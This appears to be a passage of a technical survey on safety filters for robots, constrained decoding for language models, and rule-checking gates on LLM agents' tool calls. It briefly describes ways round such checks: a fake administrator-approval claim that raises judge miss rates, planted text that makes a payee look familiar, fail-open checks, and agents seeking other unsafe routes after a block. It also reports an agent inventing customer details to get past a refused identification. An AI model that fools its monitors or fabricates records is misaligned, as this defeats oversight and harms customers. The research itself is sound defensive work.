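| No filter | 82% | 76% | 21% |
| Exact position at the start only | 21% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 27% | 56% |

KNOWS did much better than the other filter with moving obstacles but somewhat worse with static ones, where the other filter's information stayed correct. Like AEGIS, KNOWS guards only the gripper.

The attention head shows which object the model is approaching, which may not be the object the user meant. Cui and colleagues found that models often reach for the wrong object when several look alike. KNOWS would then remove that object from the list of obstacles, so the model's mistake would make the filter fail.

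### Learned filters for rules in words

Some rules have no simple geometric form, such as not spilling a drink or not putting a heavy item on a fragile surface. Tabbara and colleagues train a filter that takes the rule as text. It builds on a function h(s) that is negative in any state s that breaks the rule. The safety value V(s) is the lowest value of h that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

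V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid breaking the rule. A critic network estimates this value for each proposed action, using π0.5's internal representation of the images and the rule. If the estimate falls below a margin ε, the filter samples alternatives and, among those with estimates of at least ε, executes the one closest to the original action.

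In simulated pick-and-place, wiping and stacking tasks, the filter reduced violations and partly transferred to rules absent from training. A single filter can therefore cover several rules, but the results don't support relying on it for an arbitrary new one. Training also requires someone to define h. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on detecting violations in images, but the critic would learn any detection mistakes as part of the constraint.

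Searching for an action that passes a learned safety check also tends to find unsafe actions that the check wrongly passes. Suppose every action is unsafe, with a true value of −1, and the critic's errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each action then has a 2.3 percent chance of getting a positive estimate and so looking safe. Among 50 candidates, the chance that at least one looks safe is 68 percent. Requiring an estimate of at least 0.5 lowers this to about 7 percent, but it also blocks more safe actions.

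An optimiser that follows the critic's gradient can do worse than random sampling, because it moves towards inputs with high estimates, including those where the critic is wrong. Tests of the critic have to include the actions that the search selects as well as the model's ordinary actions, which would not reveal this problem on their own. An independent source, such as a physics simulation or a human reviewer, has to judge whether the selected actions are safe.

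## Constrained text generation

A language model that writes a program, a database query or a tool call (a request to other software) also has to obey hard constraints. For example, a program must follow the syntax of its programming language, and a tool call must contain only arguments that the tool accepts. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They draw each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far, and this process does not guarantee a valid result.

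### Removing invalid tokens

Constrained decoding, also called masking, enforces the rules as the model writes. A finite automaton can represent many of these rules. It has a limited number of states, and each state specifies which tokens may come next and which state each of them leads to. A grammar can also describe structures nested to any depth, such as brackets within brackets. Before each token, the decoder does the following:

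1. It finds the position in the automaton or grammar that the text has reached.
2. It sets the probability of a token to zero if no valid text could follow it.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities to total one and draws the next token.

Locally constrained decoding ensures that every completed output has a valid form, but the output may never be completed. In JSON, a common format for tool calls, the decoder can keep opening brackets until it reaches the length limit. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song et al., 2026) prevents this by removing every token that can't lead to a valid ending within the remaining length.

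### How masking distorts the distribution

Suppose the model starts a text with token A with probability 0.9 and with B with probability 0.1. One more token ends the text. After A, this last token is valid with probability 0.01, and after B with probability 0.9. Both A and B can lead to a valid text, so masking allows both and still picks A 90 percent of the time. Among the valid texts that the unmodified model would write, the share that starts with A is

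0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.009 / 0.099 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. In general, the exact sampler draws the next token x in proportion to

p(x | text so far) · h(text so far, x)

where h is the probability that the unmodified model would go on to complete a valid text. This is Doob's correction, described in the section on guidance, applied to text. Masking replaces h with 1 wherever it is above zero, so it treats an almost hopeless beginning like a promising one.

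*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a code model that had to call PyTorch 2.0's function for computing the rank of a matrix. The model gave a probability of 57 percent to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has. It gave 19 percent to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2 percent to an unrelated function, `matrix_power`. Masking raised `matrix_power` to 58 percent, because its name begins with "matrix_" like the removed function's, and the decoder had already written that prefix when the mask blocked "rank".

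Projection at every denoising step has a similar weakness, because it also enforces the constraint without considering how plausible the possible final outputs are. In the one-number example, it leaves samples at the edge of the narrow obstacle, close to the blocked route, much as masking leaves the code model with a function whose name resembles the blocked one.

Masking tokens is only partly similar to projecting diffusion samples. Any prefix of a valid text can be completed into a valid text, so masking never removes a token that the exact sampler could produce. A noisy sample on its way to a safe plan may lie outside the safe set, so projecting it can disrupt sampling that would have ended safely. Masking also preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, whereas projection moves the sample to the nearest safe point regardless of that point's probability. However,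 a diffusion sampler can revise the whole plan at the next step, while an ordinary autoregressive decoder can't change earlier tokens.

### Exact and approximate samplers

Rejection sampling gives the right distribution but can take too many draws. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), a language model asked for test files that followed a strict grammar produced only 2 valid drafts out of 500.

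*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (CARS; Parys, Vaidya et al., 2026) reduces the waste by learning from each draw. CARS draws a complete text without masking and records, at every position, all the tokens that would have made a valid ending impossible. It then excludes these invalid beginnings from all later draws. In the two-token example, one failed draw through A excludes every invalid ending after A, which removes 89 percent of the model's probability. The next draw is then valid with probability 0.099/0.109, or 91 percent. In this example, CARS needs two draws on average, compared with ten for rejection sampling.

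Parys and colleagues prove that the samples follow the exact distribution and that the chance of a valid draw never falls. In a test with XML, CARS needed 440 draws to produce 100 valid files, while rejection sampling did not produce 100 within 2,000 draws. CARS works poorly when invalid texts have little in common. For example, if the only rule is that the twentieth token must be a certain word, each failed draw rules out just one of a vast number of 19-token beginnings.

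Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from a masked text and improves it step by step. At each step, the sampler of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues cuts the current text w at a random point and writes a new ending with masking. It accepts the new text w′ with probability

min{1, P(w′) q(w | w′) / (P(w) q(w′ | w))}

where P is the unmodified model's probability and q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ from w. Otherwise it keeps w. Every text in the chain is valid, and the distribution converges to the exact one as the number of steps grows, but nothing indicates when the chain has run long enough. If the sampler rewrites the whole text at each step in the two-token example, the probability of A is still 34 percent after 10 steps.

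Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used the generated texts as starting inputs for an automated search for bugs in the SQLite database program. The search reached 33.7 percent of the program's branches with texts from 10-step chains, compared with 28.3 percent with masked texts.

Sequential Monte Carlo, the particle method described earlier, writes several masked texts in parallel. After each token, it weights each text by the share of probability the mask left in place, then resamples. In the two-token example, the weights are 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. With 10 particles, the chance that none starts with B is 35 percent, and the overall probability of A is 39 percent. More particles bring the probability of A closer to 9 percent. To reduce the number of particles needed, Dang and colleagues train a simpler statistical model to imitate the language model and use it to estimate h.

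AdapTrack, by Li and colleagues, goes back and changes earlier tokens. It first assumes that all unexplored continuations are valid. If it starts with A and finds that only 1 percent of A's endings are valid, it lowers its estimate for A from 0.9 to 0.009/0.109, or 8.3 percent. It then keeps A with probability 0.083/0.9, or about 9 percent, and otherwise switches to B. After it checks B's endings in the same way, the overall probability of A is exactly the correct 9 percent. The general theorem covers the relative probabilities of the texts explored during decoding.

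With a 7-billion-parameter code model, AdapTrack raised the share of correct function calls in real code from 35.6 percent with masking to 49.3 percent. On HumanEval, a set of general programming problems, the share of solved problems rose from 64.2 to 69.2 percent. In a separate test of function calls, AdapTrack ran the language model 20 to 60 percent more often than masking did.

The table adds the results of Parys and colleagues for writing database queries with an 8-billion-parameter model. They did not test AdapTrack.

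| | Distribution | Probability of A in the example | Correct queries | Texts generated per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Distorted | 90% | 52.5% | 1.0 |
| Rejection | Exact | 9% | 57.6% | 2.1 |
| CARS | Exact | 9% | 57.8% | 1.1 |
| Markov chain, 10 steps | Exact in the limit | 34% | 56.9% | 10 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles | Exact in the limit | 39% | 56.7% | 10 |
| AdapTrack | Exact among explored texts | 9% | – | – |

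All four alternatives beat masking by at least four percentage points. Their differences from one another are within the variation between runs, so the main advantage of CARS here is that it takes little compute. It suits this task because about half of the model's unconstrained queries were already valid.

### Training the model for the grammar

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to work well with masking, so that it needs no extra search at sampling time. During training, the model generates several valid outputs for each input. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output by how likely it is given the input and by how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely, without needing reference answers.

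In September 2026, the researchers compared this approach with several search and sampling methods on a 1-billion-parameter model. The tasks included listing the names in a text and translating English into glosses, a written notation for sign language.

| | Relative generation cost | Gloss translation (BLEU) | Name recognition (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, most probable token | 1 | 0.339 | 0.434 |
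| Beam search, 3 candidates | about 3 | 0.380 | 0.586 |
| Importance sampling, 10 samples | about 10 | 0.302 | 0.511 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles | about 10 | 0.236 | 0.578 |
| GrammarRL | 1, plus training | 0.554 | 0.577 |

GrammarRL did far better in translation and about as well as sequential Monte Carlo in name recognition, using a tenth of the compute for generation. Importance sampling did better at classifying scientific abstracts, scoring 0.442 against 0.400. The sampling methods also used scores for faithfulness to the input, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the distortion. But it shows that sampling more carefully from a weak model may not produce better answers.

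GrammarRL changes the model's distribution by design, so the new distribution is not guaranteed to match the original. It also has to be repeated whenever the grammar changes, which is a drawback for an agent whose tools change often.

### Language models that use diffusion

Some language models generate text by discrete diffusion, starting with a row of blanks. At each denoising step, the network outputs a probability distribution over tokens for every blank, and the sampler fills in some of them. Removing invalid tokens separately at each position does not guarantee a valid result. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a point is allowed in either position, but filling both positions independently can produce "..", which is invalid.

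Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, apply projection to the token probabilities. If x is the network's output, they look for the probabilities y that

minimise KL(x ‖ y), subject to the most probable tokens of y forming a valid text

They solve this approximately with Lagrange multipliers at every denoising step. Suppose one position has a forbidden token with probability 0.6 and an allowed one with probability 0.4. The closest solution gives each a probability of 0.5, which is like a planned path touching the edge of an obstacle. The constraint therefore holds only if the decoder picks the most probable token and breaks the tie in favour of the allowed one. A random draw would violate it half the time.

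In experiments, the projection removed every measured violation. When a given word had to appear at a given position, the violation rate fell from 97.5 percent to zero. In a toxicity test, it fell from 32.1 percent to zero at the strictest threshold, but perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another language model, rose from 46.7 to 61.6. A trained classifier defined toxicity in this test, so some of the text may still be toxic in ways the classifier misses. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports that this projection method multiplies computation by 5 to 20.

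When an automaton can express the rules, each step can be solved exactly. *DINGO* (2025) finds the most probable valid text under the network's current predictions. Dang and Ermon instead sample valid texts in proportion to their probability. Their algorithm computes the total probability of valid endings from each automaton state at each position, then uses these totals to draw the tokens. Processing sections of the text in parallel reduced the added time from 114 to 4 percent. On a benchmark of tool calls written in Python, the Dream model's accuracy rose from 22.4 to 69.7 percent.

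Even with exact sampling at every step, the finished texts can have the wrong distribution. Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026), in *Twist, Don't Tilt*, trace this to a change in the network's predictions. The sampler weighs the possible endings using the current predictions, but fills in only some of the blanks. The network then makes new predictions for the rest, and the probability of a valid ending may change. They correct this with sequential Monte Carlo, giving each particle the weight

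V_new / V_old

where V_old and V_new are the probabilities that the remaining blanks form a valid text under the old and new predictions. The weighted distribution is the exact one, though a finite number of particles only approximates it.

Automata can also become too large. If a tool call has k required fields that may appear in any order, the automaton must track which ones are already present, which takes at least 2ᵏ states, or more than a million for 20 fields. Earlier exact methods avoided this by fixing the order, which also forbids many valid calls. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the list of completed fields outside the automaton and allows any order. Removing the order restriction raised the DiffusionGemma model's accuracy on tool calls from 37.3 to 81.6 percent.

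For grammars that no automaton can represent, *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) instead checks whether each proposed token still leaves a valid way to fill the blanks. Such methods may have to reject many proposals and, as Dang and Ermon point out, can fail to find a valid text within a fixed number of attempts.

### Valid calls that do harm

Output can satisfy a format constraint and still be wrong. When Dang and Ermon constrained Dream's database queries, the share with valid syntax rose from 72.2 to 100 percent, but the share that returned the right answer rose only from 52.7 to 53.0 percent. In small Sudoku puzzles, every constrained answer had the right format and kept the given numbers, yet 7.6 percent were wrong. The automaton that enforced the constraints did not include the rules for rows, columns and boxes, which would have made it exponentially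 larger.

A grammar can prevent some harmful tool calls. If it accepts only file paths inside one folder, the model can't use a delete tool on a file elsewhere. But a call that deletes a temporary copy can have exactly the same form as one that deletes the user's only draft. Dang and Ermon warn that constrained decoding could also help someone produce malicious tool calls or database queries with valid syntax.

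A strict grammar can add a risk. If it permits only tool calls, the model cannot refuse or ask a question, so the grammar needs to allow those responses too. Whether a permitted call is harmful depends on the user's intentions, the data it affects and the agent's earlier actions, none of which are contained in the grammar of a single call.

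## Checks on the tool calls of language-model agents

Some rules for tool calls depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a shop may allow a refund only after the agent has verified the customer's identity. Developers can enforce these rules with a gate, which is a shield for tool calls.

### One rule, step by step

The gate receives the proposed call, its arguments, and the history of earlier calls and their results. It applies a rule to this information to allow or block the call. It can also return a suggestion for what the agent could do instead. A deterministic gate always returns the same decision for the same call and history.

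The refund rule can be a precondition on the refund tool:

refund(u, amount) requires an earlier call verify(u) that returned "true"

Linear temporal logic expresses the same rule as

¬refund(u) W verified(u)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until". Customer u can't receive a refund until a verification of u succeeds, and never receives one if none succeeds. The rule applies to each customer separately.

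| Proposed call | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| refund(Ana, 40) | Block, advise verify(Ana) | – |
| verify(Ana) | Allow | True |
| refund(Ben, 40) | Block, advise verify(Ben) | – |
| refund(Ana, 4000) | Allow | Refund paid |

The last refund may be a hundred times too large, but this rule doesn't cover amounts. A second rule could cap each customer's total, and a third could require the amount to come from an earlier order lookup.

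### What a gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves which policies a gate can enforce. The theory uses three definitions:

- A safety policy is one where every violation becomes certain after finitely many calls. The refund rule is a safety policy, because the first refund without verification already breaks it.
- A gate is sound if the executed calls never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes.
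- A gate is transparent if it never changes a sequence of calls that would have complied anyway.

By the main theorem, a deterministic gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety policy and a certain kind of automaton can determine from the history whether the agent has complied so far. This automaton has finitely many states, a fixed number of registers for data such as names, and counters for each customer or account.

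If both conditions hold, the gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any call that would lead to a violation. If the policy isn't a safety policy, some sequence of calls violates it even though, at every point in the sequence, the agent could still have complied by continuing differently. A transparent gate has to allow each of those calls, so it allows the violation.

An example is the policy that a confirmation must eventually follow each payment. The gate can't block the payment, because the agent may be about to confirm it, and it can't reverse the payment later. If the task has a definite end, developers can instead use a safety policy that forbids the agent from declaring the task finished while a confirmation is missing. A gate can enforce this version, but it still can't make the agent send the confirmation.

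The theorem assumes that the gate has correct information, such as whether a verification succeeded, and that a blocked call has no external effect. It ignores delays, retries and changes in the agent's later behaviour.

Developers may also want to know in advance whether a set of rules can ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can always answer this if the rules use two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. The question is decidable if the counters only rise and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Such rules include spending caps, quotas and bans on sending messages after a user has revoked access.

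### When a model has to judge the facts

Some rules depend on meaning, such as a ban on emailing personal data to outsiders. The gate then needs a judge, often another language model, which can make mistakes. A stricter threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more permitted calls. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show that the judge's information limits how good this trade-off can be. Combining several judges that see the same information can't beat this limit.

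Small risks add up over a task, as they do when a robot replans repeatedly. If 10 percent of calls are violations and the judge misses 5 percent of those, the chance of at least one missed violation in 20 independent calls is about 10 percent. Conformal calibration can limit the risk for a task of H calls to δ by limiting the miss rate per call to δ/H. The guarantee requires that violations in use be exchangeable with those in the calibration data, and meeting it may require the gate to block everything. This happened to all 23 judges that Ray tested with a 5 percent limit on a single decision, because that limit needs at least 19 violations for calibration and each calibration set had at most 18. With a 10 percent limit, one judge missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of harmless instructions.

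An attacker who can change the text the judge reads can also invalidate the calibration. Adding a short claim of administrator approval raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate, but after a block, one stops safely and the other attempts a new violation. Recordings made without a gate therefore can't show how well a gate will work. In a test with 389 tasks, one gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 other attacks succeeded only with the gate. In a larger test, the same gate reduced successful attacks from 4.7 to 0.4 percent of episodes, but it also blocked 78 percent of calls and reduced task success from 25.4 to 18.0 percent.

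### Soteria: checking the plan first

A gate may block a tool call too late for the agent to finish the task another way. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by checking a complete plan before the agent uses any tool.

A language model first translates the written policy into formal rules and writes a contract for each tool. The contract states what the tool requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its output. People then check and correct these drafts, which took a few hours for each benchmark. For each task, Soteria works as follows:

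1. A language model writes a plan as a graph, in which each step can call a tool or branch on an earlier result.
2. Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks every path through the graph. Each call must satisfy its tool's contract, no path may get stuck, and every path must obey the policy.
3. If a check fails, the model uses the error message to repair the plan. It has a limited number of attempts, after which Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.
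4. The agent carries out the plan, and a monitor checks each call against the same rules.

Suppose an airline allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and only if the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. A plan looks up the reservation, calculates the time since booking and cancels if that time is at most 24 hours. Dafny cannot prove from the two tools' guarantees and the branch condition that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip, so Soteria rejects the plan before the agent cancels anything.

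The monitor is still needed because the agent may depart from the plan and because some plans are only partly verified. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look for an alternative in the plan's remaining steps.

He and colleagues tested four language models on 207 tasks. The table shows the results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6. Toolathlon contains long tasks with files and documents.

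| | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, no gate | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Completed without a violation, no gate | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Completed without a violation, best of three other guardrails | 56.0% | 38.6% | 9.3% |
| Completed without a violation, Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models. The researchers counted violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces, so this result shows that the monitor works but is little evidence that the rules capture the policy. The researchers also corrected and added rules while auditing the results, so the rules may fit these tasks better than they would fit new tasks.

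On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria also increased the total number of completed tasks. On Toolathlon, Opus completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it, although more of them were free of violations.

The researchers also added the components one at a time on the airline tasks, using two smaller models. Verifying the plans raised violation-free success by 2 points for one model and not at all for the other. Adding a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures raised it by 4 and 6 points, and adding the monitor raised it by 10 and 24. Most of the gain came with the monitor, though the plan may have helped the agents recover from blocked calls.

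Soteria raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, because the model makes a new plan after each message from the customer. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### MENTOR: turning a manual into a shield

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) translates a company's manual into a shield that also guides the agent through the task. Language models use temporal logic to write the rules about the order of calls, and they write the rules about arguments as constraints for a solver. One model drafts the rules, another writes test cases from the manual, and the two revise their work until the rules and test cases agree.

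MENTOR turns the order rules into a game, as the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues do, in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. At each point in the game, MENTOR marks which calls are unsafe and which bring the task closer to completion.

In one example, the manual requires an agent to check the distance before booking a trip. It forbids flights below 500 kilometres and allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seat is available. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call and recommends the check. The check returns 700 kilometres, so the agent may book a flight. If it tries to book business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests economy. MENTOR also stops the agent from ending the task before the booking is confirmed, unless a limit on the number of calls has been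 reached.

MENTOR calls an action safe if it leaves at least one way to finish the task within the rules. This resembles recursive feasibility in robotics but may be weaker, because finishing the task can depend on things the agent doesn't control, such as whether a seat is still available.

MENTOR can give its advice as text or change the model's token probabilities to remove unsafe calls and favour useful ones. In the main tests, a task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. With text advice, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose by 14 to 27 percentage points across four domains, for example from 34 to 61 percent on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 3 to 14 points, though the smallest gain was within the statistical error. Llama 3.1, a weaker model, solved none of 51 banking tasks on its own, but solved 76 percent with text advice and 43 percent with changed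 token probabilities.

The gate's decisions are deterministic, but its inputs are not fully reliable. A language model converts the task and any free-text tool results into the events that the rules use. If the model misclassifies 480 kilometres as more than 500, MENTOR will apply the rule correctly and still allow a forbidden flight. The translated rules can also differ from the manual, even if they agree with test cases written by another language model.

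### The "verifier tax"

Soteria and MENTOR raised task success, but a broad survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that gates can lower it. The survey describes a "verifier tax", in which blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 percent of tasks completed both correctly and safely in most settings. It attributes this to agents looking for other unsafe routes after a block, and lists the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate).

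The evidence comes from one study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open-weight models on airline and retail tasks, with and without added planning and verification steps. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, so it was not a deterministic gate.

| | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier |
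|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was close to zero without the verifier, and adding the verifier never lowered it. The study therefore doesn't show that enforcement reduces safe success. Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" to mean the longer conversations and extra computation. With the verifier, the models processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

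Invented customer details were the most common violation. In one case, a customer declined to identify themselves, and the agent entered "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, which the tool accepted. This agent had no verifier, so blocking can't have caused it to invent the details. The 94 percent figure, from GPT-OSS-20B's retail tasks, probably excludes many such violations, since a later audit found a violation in almost every one of those tasks that succeeded.

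The study shows that a verifier may fail to make a weak agent both safe and useful. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the claim as "Very Low", their lowest grade.

### Gates that raise task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four deterministic gates on 50 airline tasks. The airline's tools accept any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. In 78 percent of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. A gate that blocks a forbidden change can therefore also prevent a failure.

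With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. In a repeat with three times as many trials, it rose from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The share of tasks solved in all five trials rose from 8 to 26 percent. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but the researchers didn't repeat that test.

The gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, and nearly all of it came from the gate that checks whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. All 161 of that gate's blocks were correct. The baggage gate was correct in only 2 of 42 blocks, which shows that a deterministic gate can be consistently wrong.

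In a retail test where the tools already enforced most of the rules, the success rate was 62.5 percent without gates and 57.8 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Gates also don't ensure that an agent recovers after a call is blocked. In one airline task, the agent was repeatedly blocked for the same reason and failed all five trials.

These results are compatible with those of Sah and colleagues. Blocking a forbidden call improves task success if the call would have ruined the result and the agent can find a permitted alternative. A gate reduces success if it blocks correct calls, as in Ray's larger test. Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the same tasks they used to write them, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

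### How deployed systems enforce their rules

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. They found 5,017 constraints, 78 percent of which the programs enforced in code. But 67 percent of the constraints on the request itself, such as instructions and output formats, appeared only in the prompt. Code could have checked 268 of the constraints left to the prompt.

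To find missing constraints, one AI agent worked out which constraints each call needed from a description of its purpose, without seeing the code. Another agent extracted the constraints that the code enforced, and human reviewers checked the work. About 82 percent of the calls had code checks both before and after them, but only 5.3 percent satisfied every constraint they needed, and 63 percent of all needed constraints were not fully met. Most of these gaps were harmless, but about 7 percent allowed a harmful effect that the missing constraint would have prevented or limited.

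Some checks allow a call when the check itself malfunctions. Gemini CLI, a programming assistant, has an optional check that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the call. The gates of Reddy and colleagues also allow a call if the gate crashes. Neither design is sound in Ray's sense, because a fault can let a violation through.

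Weng and colleagues reproduced 38 harmful failures and wrote code to enforce the missing constraints. The code prevented the original failure in all 38 cases and every known variant of it in 23.

### What the logs leave out

A rule that depends on earlier events also needs the right record of those events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied five temporal-logic rules to recorded runs from existing security benchmarks. Each rule required approval before one type of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules flagged 70.1 percent of successful attacks in one benchmark and 71.8 percent in another, but also 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

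The rules were imprecise mainly because the logs contained almost no approvals. In the first benchmark, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user can never approve anything. The rules therefore flagged every risky type of action. The logs also lacked timestamps and records of how each call changed the system.

Rules that used more of the history did better. When a payment rule flagged only recipients absent from earlier account data, false alarms fell from 44 to 24 percent of harmless banking runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. However, an attacker could plant text that made a new recipient look familiar. The researchers prevented this by trusting a recipient only if the name came from the answer to a lookup the agent had made.

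One proposal is to record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the data, any approval, and the state before and after the tool call.

### How far the comparison with robots goes

A robot's safety filter can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, because similar movements usually have similar effects. Tool calls have no comparable measure of distance, since two account numbers that differ by one digit may belong to different people. Even for an amount of money, the nearest permitted value may be wrong. Reducing a refund from 120 to 100 satisfies a limit of 100, but the customer may be owed 120.

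Robots also have equations of motion, whose errors engineers can measure. Tool contracts are the closest equivalent for agents, but they cover only the tool's direct result. A contract can guarantee that a tool sends an email, but not how the recipient will respond. Soteria checks each result against the contract and stops if they disagree, but by then the call has taken effect.

The agent's log may also not reflect the current state, because other people and programs act too. A passenger may board a flight just after the agent has checked that the ticket is unused. Reading the database immediately before cancelling the ticket leaves less time for such a change, but ruling it out requires the tool to check and cancel in a single operation.

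Many robots can stop safely, and blocking a tool call is a similar fallback. It changes nothing by itself, so Ray's gate always has a permitted option. But doing nothing can harm the user. If an agent has cancelled a traveller's old flight and the gate then blocks the new booking, the traveller has no flight, even though every executed call may have obeyed the rules.

Software agents have two advantages over robots. A log can record each tool call exactly, without the noise of a camera or distance sensor, although the tool's answer may still be false. A gate can also stop a call before it has any effect, whereas a moving robot needs time to brake.

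A system can use rejection sampling by drawing complete plans until one passes every check, as long as it does so before executing anything. But redrawing one call at a time distorts the distribution of plans in the same way as masking tokens.

| Guarantee for robots | Does it carry over to tool calls? |
|---|---|
| Projection returns the nearest safe plan | No, because tool calls have no meaningful distance |
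| Barrier functions keep a continuous motion safe | No, because calls are separate events |
| Rejection samples from the restricted distribution | Yes, for complete plans drawn before execution |
| A shield computed from a finite model prevents violations | Yes, if the model includes every possible tool result |
| A safe fallback is always available | Yes, for safety policies on executed calls, but an unfinished task may still cause harm |
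| Conformal calibration limits the risk | Only if calls made with the gate in place resemble the calibration data |
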